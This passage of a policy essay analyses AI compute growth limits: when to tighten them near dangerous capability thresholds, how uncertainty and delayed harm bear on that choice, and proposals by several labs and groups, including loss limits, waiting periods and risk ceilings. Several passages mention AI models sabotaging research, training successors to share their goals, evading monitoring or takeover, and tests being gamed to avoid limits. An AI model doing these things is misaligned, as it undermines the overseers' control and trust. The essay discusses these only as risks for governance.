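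Loosening the limit elsewhere may be politically impossible, but most of the benefit comes from the extra time in the dangerous step. If a regulator keeps three years for each of the other steps and allows six for the dangerous one, total risk over the 15 years is 2.5, compared with 2.4 under the best division of that time and 3.2 under a constant allowance.

The square root depends on the assumption that doubling the time halves the risk. If doubling the time quartered the risk, a ninefold difference in danger would call for about twice the time instead of three times. Some risk may also remain however long people prepare, which wouldn't affect the best division of time but would make every slowdown less valuable.

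It matters more whether preparation carries over from one step to the next. The model counts only the time spent within a step, which is why slowing down too early did so badly. felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that preparation achieves most in a "critical window" just before a dangerous ability arrives, when researchers can experiment on models that nearly have it. A pause well before the window would freeze development when preparation is less productive, and might add no time inside the window once growth resumed.

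Suppose that a year of preparation counts fully during the dangerous step, half one step earlier and a quarter two steps earlier. Time after the dangerous step comes too late. With 12 years in total, the useful preparation is:

| Years spent on each step | Useful years before the end of the dangerous third step |
|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 5.25 |
| 2, 2, 6, 2 | 7.5 |
| 2, 6, 2, 2 (too early) | 5.5 |
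| 2, 2, 2, 6 (too late) | 3.5 |

Slowing down one step too early is now slightly better than the constant rule, while slowing down one step too late is much worse. If each step of distance multiplies the value of a year by the same factor, slowing early beats the constant rule whenever that factor is above about 0.38. A regulator who expects at least that share of the value to carry over from one step to the next should therefore tighten early when in doubt. Much work on safeguards probably carries over, such as DNA screening, which doesn't depend on which model comes next. But a method for controlling one generation of AI may fail on its successor.

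Staying longer at a level can also add risk. felipecalerof mentions that it gives thieves more time to steal a model and rivals more time to catch up. Tsur and Zemel distinguish an unknown threshold, which is harmless to anyone who stays at the same level, from a random event that can happen in any year, such as a disease outbreak that depends partly on the weather. A dangerous model that remains available is more like the random event.

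If a level carries an extra yearly risk of a compared with the next level, the risk of the step becomes

r/t + a·t,

which is lowest at t = √(r/a). With r = 9 and a = 0.25, the best time is six years and the risk is 3.0. Taking 12 years would raise it to 3.75. But a is positive only if moving on makes the world safer, for instance because better models help defenders more than attackers. If the next level is just as dangerous or worse, there's no reason to hurry towards it. In a later survey, Tsur and Zemel (2021), in *Resource Management Under Catastrophic Threats*, find that the best response varies a great deal with what triggers a catastrophe and what happens after it.

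### When nobody knows which step is dangerous

The regulator in the example knew that the third step was the dangerous one. Suppose instead that the regulator has only a best guess, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other three steps. The best division then uses the expected value of r for each step:

| Confidence in the guess | Best time for the suspected step | Best time for each other step | Expected total risk |
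|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (no information) | 3.0 years | 3.0 years | 4.0 |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 2.7 years | 3.9 |
| 80% | 5.1 years | 2.3 years | 3.5 |
| 100% | 6.0 years | 2.0 years | 3.0 |

Even a regulator who guesses right half the time can lower the risk by only about 3%. At that accuracy, giving the suspected step its full six years does harm, because it is better than the constant rule only if the regulator is right more than 62.5% of the time. So the amount of tightening should depend on how well tests can locate the threshold as well as on how dangerous it is.

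With no information about where the threshold lies, which is the most favorable case for a constant allowance, each of the four steps has a 25% chance of containing it. But each safe step leaves fewer places for the threshold, so the chance that it lies in the next step rises to 33%, then 50% and finally 100%. Economists use the term "hazard" for the chance that the next step contains the threshold, given that all earlier steps were safe.

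Whether to slow down as the hazard rises depends on what limits the total time. Suppose there is a deadline, perhaps because the limit expires or a rival country will catch up. If the first step takes three years and proves safe, and nine years remain for three steps equally likely to contain the threshold, each should still take three years. Tsur and Zemel likewise observe that, for unknown thresholds in general, the original plan already allows for what safe passage will reveal, so the manager has no reason to revise it until the harm occurs.

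Now suppose that there is no deadline but that each year of delay has a fixed cost c, such as the medical progress people go without. The regulator then minimises hazard × r/t + c·t for the next step, so the best speed is proportional to 1/√hazard. If the first step should take three years, the others go like this:

| Steps passed safely | Hazard in the next step | Best time with a 12-year deadline | Best time if each year has the same cost |
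|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 3.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 1 | 33% | 3.0 years | 3.5 years |
| 2 | 50% | 3.0 years | 4.2 years |
| 3 | 100% | 3.0 years | 6.0 years |

The difference arises because the threshold will probably turn up before the last step. Society spends six slow years on that step only if the threshold hasn't turned up by then, so at the outset the expected delay from those years is small. Under a deadline, years set aside for the last step count in full, because they are unavailable for earlier steps.

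Climate economics uses a similar trade-off. In *Watch Your Step*, Lemoine and Traeger (2014) simulated a policymaker who sets a carbon tax while learning where a climate tipping point lies. The possibility of tipping raises the optimal tax by a growing amount over time and lowers peak warming by up to 0.5°C. In an earlier version, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012), it raises the near-term tax by up to 45%. The tax rises because more emissions make tipping more likely and may do more damage in a climate that has already tipped.

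The percentages don't carry over to AI, because they depend on models of the climate and the economy. The structure is more useful. Unlike the four-step example, Lemoine and Traeger allow for the possibility that there is no threshold within reach. Suppose there is a 50% chance of this, and a 12.5% chance for each of the four steps that it contains the threshold. After one, two and three safe steps, the hazard rises only to 14%, 17% and 20%, while the chance that a threshold lies ahead falls from 50% to 43%, 33% and 20%. If each year of delay causes the same loss, the best speed in the last step is about four fifths of the speed in the first, compared with half in the earlier example.

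The hazard, meaning the chance of crossing the threshold at the next step if earlier steps were safe, can fall as compute grows. Suppose the threshold has a 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% chance of lying in each of four successive steps, and there is a 25% chance that no threshold exists. The hazard then falls from 40% to 33%, 25% and 17%, and the allowance should loosen after each safe step. A rule that automatically tightens the limit as compute grows is therefore justified only if there is evidence that the hazard will rise.

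Thresholds can also affect one another. *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016) models three climate tipping points where crossing one can change the chance of crossing the others. Automated AI research could similarly affect the chance of crossing thresholds in biology and cyber offence. A regulator who sets r for the step that may lead to automated research should therefore include the dangers that research would make more likely, even if the research itself harms nobody.

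### When harm comes late

Harm may not appear until years after a threshold is crossed, though the discussion so far has treated the absence of harm as proof that the threshold lies further on. Liski and Salanié give the example of a skater on thin ice, who may still have time to turn back after the first crack appears and before the ice breaks. In their model nobody can observe the crack, so a year without harm may mean either that no one has crossed the threshold or that the harm is still to come.

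They call the chance that a catastrophe is already on its way the legacy of the past. To see how much it matters, take the four equally likely steps again. Suppose that the first step takes three years at a steady pace and that the delay before harm is random (exponentially distributed) with a known average. If the three years pass without harm, the chances are:

| Average delay before harm | Chance that developers have already crossed the threshold | Chance that it lies in the next step |
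|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 33% |
| 6 months | 5% | 32% |
| 5 years | 20% | 27% |
| 20 years | 24% | 25% |

If the average delay before an attack is 20 years, three years without one provide almost no evidence about the risk. This is a serious problem for biology, where a capable model might be available for years before anyone used it in an attack. It should matter less for cyber offence, where tests reveal the ability directly and criminals often act sooner.

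Late harm affects the stopping rule too. When reducing the dangerous quantity does little to limit the damage, Liski and Salanié find that growth should stop where

gain = a/(a + ρ) × [(1 − p) · h · D + p · D′].

Here a is the yearly rate at which a triggered catastrophe breaks out, so the average delay is 1/a, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts future harm. The chance that the catastrophe is already on its way is p, the hazard per unit of further growth is h, the damage is D, and the increase in damage per further unit is D′. The first term in the brackets is the risk of triggering a catastrophe, and the second is the risk of making an existing one worse. The factor in front gives less weight to later harm. With a discount rate of 4%, it is 0.83 for an average delay of five years and 0.56 for 20 years.

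If restraint would hardly soften the catastrophe, a higher chance that it is already on its way leads to more growth, because people may as well enjoy the benefits before it arrives. If cutting back does limit the damage, the best policy may be to retreat, wait for the worry about past steps to fade, and then grow again, possibly beyond the old level. Liski and Salanié apply this to a pandemic, where a strict lockdown can come before a period of rising infections.

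For AI, the choice between these policies depends partly on whether anyone can withdraw a dangerous model. A company can shut down access to a closed model, so waiting after a large step could limit the damage, but nobody can recall an open model that thousands of people have downloaded. Even for open models, the fatalistic argument is weak. Liski and Salanié assume a single catastrophe that ends everything, whereas AI has several thresholds, so having crossed one is a poor reason to be careless about the next.

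### Waiting or trying it out

If crossing a threshold safely teaches little, a regulator may hope to learn by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can adopt a new technology one sector at a time. The new technology grows faster than the old one but may bring a disaster, after which some sectors could not switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people grow more confident that none will come. The best plan in the model is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later.

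In their worked example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. Half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because the potential damage grows with the technology's capability, while the growing benefits will still be large after a short wait.

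This result seems to contradict the case where each safe step makes the next one more dangerous because the two models involve different uncertainties. Acemoglu and Lensman ask whether the technology is disastrous at all, and by their formula 20 years without a disaster lower the chance that it is from 20% to about 8%. If a threshold surely lies somewhere ahead, learning that the steps already taken were safe concentrates the danger in the remaining ones. Both kinds of doubt exist for AI, so there is no general rule for whether to loosen or tighten a limit after safe steps.

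Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at the same rate whether or not they use the technology, and they acknowledge that early use might teach more. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that harms come to light only through use. In a model with two periods, let b be the benefit in each period, d the damage if AI is harmful, and μ the chance that it is. Full adoption in the first period reveals the truth. If people can then abandon harmful AI, full adoption is worth

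b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b,

where δ is the weight on the second period. With b = 1, d = 4, μ = 30% and δ = 0.9, the first period loses 0.2 on average, but the second adds 0.63, so the trial is worthwhile. If people can't abandon harmful AI, they also expect a further loss of 0.81 in the second period, and full adoption is a mistake.

Gans summarises how learning changes the best rate of adoption in the first period. An optimist here is someone who expects the benefits to exceed the damage:

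| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower for optimists, can be faster for pessimists |
| In a laboratory or with time | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

Both papers study how widely people use AI, whereas a growth limit restricts the size of the models developers may train. Nobody can fully examine the next model without training it, so some growth in compute is necessary for learning. But developers can test a new model before releasing it, which keeps the trial reversible as long as the model doesn't escape or get stolen. Small increases in compute, with thorough testing between them, would therefore provide much of the information that Gans wants from early adoption. They would reveal less about harms that depend on how millions of people behave, such as the effects of AI on education,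 but the three thresholds don't matter for those harms.

### Does each extra year help more or less?

If the risk is r/t, each extra year helps less than the one before. When r = 9, going from one year to two removes 4.5 units of risk, but going from five years to six removes only 0.3. This is why the model spreads time over all the steps. In an online exchange, the philosopher Will MacAskill asked Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, whether Dai thought that small slowdowns do very little. Dai gave three reasons why the returns to extra time might rise, or at least fall more slowly.

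One is that several problems may all need solving. Dai compared the function f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10) with its fourth power. If x is the number of extra years and f is the chance of solving one problem, the fourth power is the chance of solving four independent ones:

| Extra years | One problem | Four problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6% |
| 10 | 75% | 32% |
| 20 | 88% | 59% |
| 30 | 94% | 77% |

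For one problem, the first ten years add 25 percentage points and the next ten add half as many. For four problems, the second ten years add slightly more than the first. With n problems, returns rise until each problem has a 1 − 1/n chance of being solved, then fall. Returns peak after 10 years for four problems and after 33 years for 20.

Rising returns can favour one long halt over several short slowdowns. Suppose that two steps each pose four such problems and that there are ten extra years to divide between them. If the steps threaten separate harms, giving all ten years to one step adds 25 percentage points to its chance of success, while giving five years to each adds 11 points per step, or 22 in total. But if failure at either step would be final, the goal is to succeed at both, and the chance of that is 2.0% with all the time in one step and 3.0% with an even split. For the gravest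 risks, then, Dai's example does not refute the argument for spreading the time.

Dai's other two reasons involve longer periods. People with enhanced intelligence might come of age during a pause and speed up the work, each generation more than the last. Or humanity might at some point understand enough to make good decisions about AI from then on, and the time just before that point would be extremely valuable. Either reason could justify a pause of decades, but neither helps much in deciding how to divide a few years between steps.

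Some people expect safety research to yield more near a threshold because AI will help with it. Carlsmith puts a lot of weight on this, since human researchers are scarce and slow. Dai doubts that it will work for problems where human judgement is the only way to measure progress, because an AI may find it easier to persuade people than to solve the problem. If Dai is right, there is good reason to slow down near a threshold for work that people can check, such as repairing software, but less reason to save time for questions where they can't check the answers.

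felipecalerof generally prefers a gradual slowdown but lists cases where a complete pause could be better. One is that harm jumps very sharply with capability, and another is that no early signs show where the danger lies. A pause might also be right if preparation is about equally productive at any distance from the threshold, or if it takes so long that even very slow growth would leave too little time.

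## Proposals for limits that tighten, and the objections to them

Between June and November 2026, felipecalerof, the AI Futures Project, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive Amodei all proposed ways to slow AI development. None of them relies mainly on a constant growth allowance for training compute. They differ in what sets off a limit, what it restricts and how it loosens again:

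| Proposal | Trigger | What it limits | How it loosens |
|---|---|---|---|
| felipecalerof | Dangerous test results, or signs that AI is speeding up AI research | Each company's yearly research compute, and the size of single training runs | The caps rise over time, and faster for a company with an approved safety case |
| AI Futures Project, compute shares | AI that can do all software engineering, or earlier | The share of compute for capabilities research | The government adjusts the shares after measuring capability |
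| AI Futures Project, model age | The same | Use of models less than about nine months old for AI research | Each model becomes available as it ages |
| AI Futures Project, risk ceiling | Outside assessors' estimate of a company's risk | Risk per month | Better safeguards lower the estimate |
| Pachocki | A model about to cross an agreed level of loss | Further reductions in loss | Monitoring of AI reaches an agreed milestone |
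| Amodei | A new model that advances the frontier | Use of that model for AI research | A fixed number of days passes |

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

### Limits on research compute

Since final training runs use only about a tenth of a company's research compute, felipecalerof would cap the total compute each company may use for research in a year, including failed runs. Just below the cap, companies would pay a tax that rises with their compute use. A separate cap on single training runs would stop a company from putting its whole research compute budget into one very large model.

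The choice between a cap and a tax depends on how harm rises with compute. If harm jumps at a certain level of compute, a cap is better because it keeps developers below that level, whereas a regulator would have to guess what tax rate would do so. If harm rises smoothly, a tax is better because companies can still pay to do their most valuable work. felipecalerof therefore uses caps against catastrophic misuse and loss of control, and a tax against social harms that people need time to adapt to. A tax also deters less as AI becomes more profitable and companies become more willing to pay it.

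Caps on research compute are harder to enforce than caps on training runs, because research consists of many small jobs that a company could label as customer service workloads. Caps on individual companies also restrain only the leaders, so more companies may catch up with the frontier. A company could also split itself in two to get a second allowance.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how auditors could check such a limit. Each company would keep a database of every job its chips run, recording the chip-hours, user, model and data. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. They argue that the basic version of this accounting is too easy to cheat, but that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to deceive the auditors.

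The AI Futures Project suggests an even smaller share for capabilities research. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5%. Regulators can't easily tell safety research from capabilities research, so companies would publish the code and results of the safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would then pay for all of the work but share the benefit with its rivals. But companies may keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, which makes the experiments less relevant.

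The AI Futures Project acknowledges a deeper problem with a constant share, which is that it gains most of its time at relatively low capability, where time is worth least. Suppose three equal steps in capability would take 12, 4 and 2 months at full speed, because AI speeds up the research as it improves. A rule that cuts the pace to a third adds 24, 8 and 4 months. Two thirds of the extra time comes in the first step, before AI is capable enough to help much with safety research, and only a ninth comes in the last. Adding 12 months to each step instead would require cutting the pace to a half, then a quarter, then a seventh of full speed.

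A constant growth allowance has the same weakness if automated research keeps improving algorithms faster and faster.

### Waiting periods for new models

One rule would tighten without any decision by a regulator. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies should do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. A nine-month-old model is nearly as good as the newest when progress is slow but far behind it when progress is fast, so the rule restricts companies more as progress speeds up.

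Amodei proposes a much shorter wait. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer and that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up. His second essay, from November, calls for a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Parekh reports that the law would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days. As a first step, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models.

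How much these waits slow research depends on how fast AI improves. If its productivity as a researcher grows steadily, the permitted model is this productive compared with the newest one:

| Waiting period | Productivity doubles every 12 months | Productivity doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 97% | 90% |
| 60 days | 89% | 63% |
| 90 days | 84% | 50% |
| 9 months | 59% | 13% |

The 14-day wait hardly matters at the slower pace and reduces AI's productivity by only a tenth at the faster one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time. Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

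Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait absurdly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down isn't enough and the driver has to stop. The comparison fits if the danger depends only on how far development goes, but less well if people can use the extra time to reduce the danger, though 14 days is very little time for that. Häggström imagines six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off, and waiting 14 days for each would add only 12 weeks in total.

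The nine-month rule has two other advantages. The public would get a model before its developer could use it for AI research, which would give outsiders time to find its dangers. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. But auditors would have to decide which uses of AI count as AI research, and a company could still do that research with people and older models.

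### A ceiling on monthly risk

The AI Futures Project's preferred rule limits risk directly. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk each company would pose over a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. A company whose risk was too high would have to reduce it, whether by slowing down, withdrawing a model or using a safer but less efficient design.

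The group offers a ceiling of 1% existential risk per company per month, and stresses that this is only an example. It supposes that the year and a half of full-speed development from automated coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It also supposes that the rule could lower this to about 40% while the US stayed ahead of China. With three companies at the frontier for 18 months, there are 54 company-months, and if x is the risk in each,

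1 − (1 − x)⁵⁴ = 0.40, so x ≈ 0.94%.

This matches the group's figure of roughly 1%, but only if the dangerous period still lasts 18 months. If the slowdown stretched it to 30 months and each company used its full 1% every month, the total risk would be about 60%. A monthly ceiling therefore doesn't limit total risk by itself. It has to fall if the period gets longer or another company reaches the frontier.

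A risk of 1% a month is extremely high by the standards of other industries. The group notes that US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure condition at most once in a billion flight hours. Converted to an hourly rate, 1% a month is almost 14,000 times higher, and the outcome would be far worse.

A major advantage of a constant monthly ceiling on risk over a constant ceiling on growth is that it would slow developers by the right amount in the dangerous step without the regulator having to calculate that amount. This is because, in the model of the best speed for each step, the best division of time keeps risk per year the same throughout. The result depends on the assessors being right and companies going as fast as the ceiling allows. If the assessors thought the step was only a quarter as dangerous as it was, developers would go through it twice as fast as they should, which would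 double its risk.

The rule gives assessors a lot of discretion. Companies would press them to find low risks, and a government could use their judgements to punish a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project concedes that a limit on compute treats companies more equally and makes corruption easier to catch, since a company either exceeded the limit or didn't. Using several assessors, and weighting their judgements the same way for every company, would reduce favouritism but wouldn't help much if they all shared the same mistaken view of how dangerous the next model was.

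### The dispute over limits on loss

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a level of loss that none of them will go below until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. His example of such a milestone is finding a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read an AI's written reasoning for signs of misconduct (full passage quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). After reaching the first milestone, developers would agree on another limit and milestone.

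OpenAI's chief scientist expects new transformative abilities when loss on the company's own test reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know which ones. If loss was still about 0.90 when it began to fall faster in February 2026, then on the new trend that Cotra and Denain measured, it would reach 0.70 around June 2027 and 0.68 about seven weeks later. Developers would therefore need to agree on the limit well before a model reached that range.

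Loss has two advantages over raw compute as the measure for a growth limit. It falls when algorithms improve as well as when runs get bigger, so a limit on loss works much like a limit on the effective compute of pretraining. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase prefers loss to compute for this reason. Developers can also forecast loss before a large run, so the limit could stop the run before it starts.

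Kaplan replied on 4 December that loss is useful for tracking progress but has three drawbacks as a limit, the first being that it misses reinforcement learning. A limit at a loss of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which had a much higher capability score. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability and no upper bound. Low loss is therefore a good reason for caution, but a model with high loss may still be capable enough to need it.

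The second drawback is that developers can make loss look worse on purpose. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Kaplan thinks they would give up almost nothing by doing this. Suppose a developer takes a fifth of the probability a model gives each token and spreads it evenly over the whole vocabulary. The model's loss rises by up to 0.22, so it could go from 0.70 to nearly 0.92, worse than GPT-4o's. But the model's first choice at each position stays the same, so it can still work almost as well as before. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a cruder example. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite loss on any text containing one, but could be extremely capable.

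An auditor with access to the model could easily correct for either trick. Larsen and colleagues suggest reading the training code and data, and training the model briefly to reveal abilities the company has hidden. They admit that some cases would be unclear, for instance if a company had a good technical reason to train its model to predict several tokens at once. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to game than most other plausible measures. That may be true for a company acting in good faith, but a developer trying to avoid a limit would have a strong incentive to look for exceptions.

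The third drawback is the most serious because a loss limit could make things worse. If companies can't improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a model can learn to get high scores in ways its developers didn't intend. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training, and that Kaplan says there is evidence flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Lorica, summarising the same essay, adds that companies could use the time under a limit to find better ways to train.

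Larsen and colleagues go further than Kaplan on reinforcement learning. They think today's pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone, and that such researchers could probably build even smarter AI despite the limit. They still support the limit because an incomplete rule can be a first step towards a complete one. This addresses the complaint that loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning, but doesn't fully address the worry that a limit would push companies towards the riskier kind of training.

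Adding a limit on total training compute, including reinforcement learning, would leave fewer gaps. But neither limit would restrain a company that found a better reinforcement learning algorithm.

Kaplan's own proposal, according to Faisal, is to keep sharing loss data but add three other measures: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results. These measures are much closer to the actual dangers, but none is available for an untrained model. They suit deciding how to use a model or whether to train the next one, while loss is more useful for stopping a run before it starts.

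Comparing models from different companies is a smaller problem. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models cut text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If one model uses 30% more tokens than another and predicts the whole text equally well, its loss per token is 0.69 when the other's is 0.90. The first model would seem to have entered the window that worries Pachocki while the other was still far from it. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens fixes this, and several OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment would be easy. Companies would also need a common test text, which Larsen and colleagues think a third party could provide.

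Deciding when the limit should loosen is much harder. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to continue, and that researchers are unlikely to find a way soon. If he is right, a strict milestone would turn the limit into an indefinite halt, and a lenient one would let companies continue with little gain in safety. Pachocki also doesn't say who would judge whether developers had reached the milestone.

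### A ceiling that does not rise

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, published a draft agreement that starts from an absolute ceiling, a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The ban is meant to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. The ceiling is about a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra, and equals the 2022 starting point of the proposed growth limit of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year.

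An absolute ceiling suits someone who thinks that the danger depends on how far development goes and that more time won't make the next step much safer. The regulator only has to stay safely below a threshold, which doesn't require locating it exactly. But society loses the benefits of every model above the ceiling, including those that would have been harmless.

Even a fixed ceiling doesn't stop capability from growing. If algorithms improve by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, then in two and a half years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will achieve what takes 10²⁵ today. The draft therefore also restricts some AI research. Without such restrictions, or a ceiling that falls as algorithms improve, a seemingly absolute limit would let capability grow each year by an amount nobody chose.

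felipecalerof points out that a slowdown can be combined with a halt. Development might slow on the way to a dangerous ability, pause just before it, and then continue slowly. If new dangers kept appearing, the speed limit might have to be permanent.

### Overhang

Any limit that works leaves developers able to build stronger systems than the law permits. felipecalerof describes a six-month pause in large training runs during which chips and algorithms keep improving. When the pause ends, developers can do a much larger run and make better use of it, so capability catches up quickly. If the dangerous period comes during the catch-up, people have less time in it than they would have had without the pause.

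The size of the overhang depends on what the limit covers. Suppose that, without a limit, training compute would keep growing by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and algorithms by 0.4. After three years, the strongest possible run would exceed the strongest permitted one by these factors:

| Limit | Overhang in effective compute after three years |
|---|---|
| Training compute grows by 0.2 orders a year | 32-fold |
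| Training compute grows by 0.1 orders a year | 63-fold |
| Training compute stays fixed | 126-fold |
| Pretraining loss stays fixed | 2,000-fold |

Tightening the allowance from 0.2 to 0.1 orders of magnitude for three years only doubles the overhang. Most of the overhang comes from having any limit, so it is a much stronger objection to growth limits in general than to tightening them near a threshold. A fixed loss limit creates far more overhang because it also prevents developers from using better algorithms for pretraining. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on those algorithms too. The last row overstates the difference somewhat, since companies could still use new methods in later training.

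All four figures are probably too high. Chipmakers improve their products partly by making more of them, so felipecalerof expects lower demand during a long slowdown to delay better hardware. This effect is plausible over five years but would hardly matter over six months.

An overhang also makes a limit harder to enforce while the limit lasts. As chips and algorithms improve, more companies and countries can afford to exceed it, and those who do gain more. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, its plan for an international slowdown, the AI Futures Project worries most that countries could exploit an overhang if the agreement collapsed, putting large numbers of chips back into AI research and setting off a very fast takeoff. The plan therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which would leave less compute to exploit after a collapse.

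An overhang does most harm when a limit ends all at once. With a 63-fold overhang, a developer could increase training compute by 1.8 orders of magnitude in a single run, which would take nine years under an allowance of 0.2 orders a year. A law that tightens a limit should therefore also set how quickly the limit loosens. Larsen and colleagues add that a temporary limit can still be worthwhile if the benefit of the time gained outweighs the harm of faster progress afterwards. That depends on what people do with the time, and on whether the limit lasts until developers have passed the dangerous level.

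### Rivals who do not slow down

A country that slows down alone may lose its lead, and then have to choose between giving up the limit and letting a less careful rival reach the threshold first. Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, longer than the current lead, because Chinese companies learn from American models and algorithms. Domestic limits can therefore gain about a year at most. An international agreement could gain several years or even decades.

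A slowdown uses up a lead more gradually than a halt. Suppose a rival is a year behind and its effective compute keeps growing by 1.1 orders of magnitude a year. If the leader's largest run may grow by only 0.2 orders a year, better algorithms raise its effective growth to 0.6, and the rival catches up after 2.2 years. If the leader tightens the allowance to 0.1 orders from the start, the rival catches up after 1.8 years. As with overhang, most of the effect comes from having a limit at all rather than from tightening it. But the dangerous step in the earlier examples lasted six years, and a one-year lead would run out well before then under either limit.

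Slowing down can also slow a rival, who then has less to copy and steal. The AI Futures Project argues that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined state, so racing ahead could give China the same abilities shortly afterwards. If the companies improved their security during a slowdown, their lead at the most dangerous stage might grow. This argument holds only if they secure their models in that time, and until they do, a stolen model could end the slowdown at once.

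According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers that the US has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees. The AI Futures Project would also adjust its risk ceiling in response to China, raising it if China sped up and lowering it if China introduced similar rules. That would keep the US from falling behind, but it would also loosen the limit when the race was most dangerous.

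### The case for a constant rule

With a constant growth allowance, companies know years ahead how large their training runs may be. Auditors need only count operations, and nobody gains by doing badly on a test because test results don't affect the limit. A government can't easily use the rule to favour one company. A constant allowance also does better than a tightened one if the regulator slows the wrong step too often.

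It is less simple than it looks, though, because someone still has to choose between raw and effective compute, and a raw limit loosens as algorithms improve faster.

felipecalerof suggests two ways to keep some of the simplicity in a limit that changes. One is a circuit-breaker, which tightens the limit automatically when a measurement crosses a set level. The other is a schedule based on forecasts, which applies unless the regulator overrides it. Both avoid a long argument at the moment of danger, when a central authority might be too slow. The schedule is easier for companies to plan around, but the poor record of AI forecasts on timing makes the circuit-breaker the better choice for a threshold.

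A law could combine a circuit-breaker with a nearly constant rule. The largest run might normally grow by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, and by 0.1 after a warning. The law would set both rates, the tests and the conditions for returning to the higher rate in advance. Companies would then have a reason to make their models fail the tests, so outsiders would need enough access to run the tests properly. The AI Futures Project thinks that training a model on the relevant tasks, and having AI auditors search the company's research for attempts to hide abilities, would probably catch such cheating.

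Unlike a rule based entirely on capability, this one would still limit training runs if the tests failed. A company that hid an ability could avoid the lower rate but would still have to obey the higher one. A false alarm would also do fairly little harm. A year at the lower rate would leave the limit 0.1 orders of magnitude below where it would otherwise be, which is half a year's normal growth, and the law could let companies make up the difference gradually afterwards.

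People disagree about how early to create such powers. felipecalerof notes that a weak version now would make a stronger one easier to introduce later, but that a government with the power to slow AI might use it when another tool would be better. The AI Futures Project wants moderate trials immediately and strict limits by the time AI can do all software engineering, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. It would start with a requirement to use 5% to 20% of compute for published safety research, because that would do some good even if nobody needed the stricter limits.
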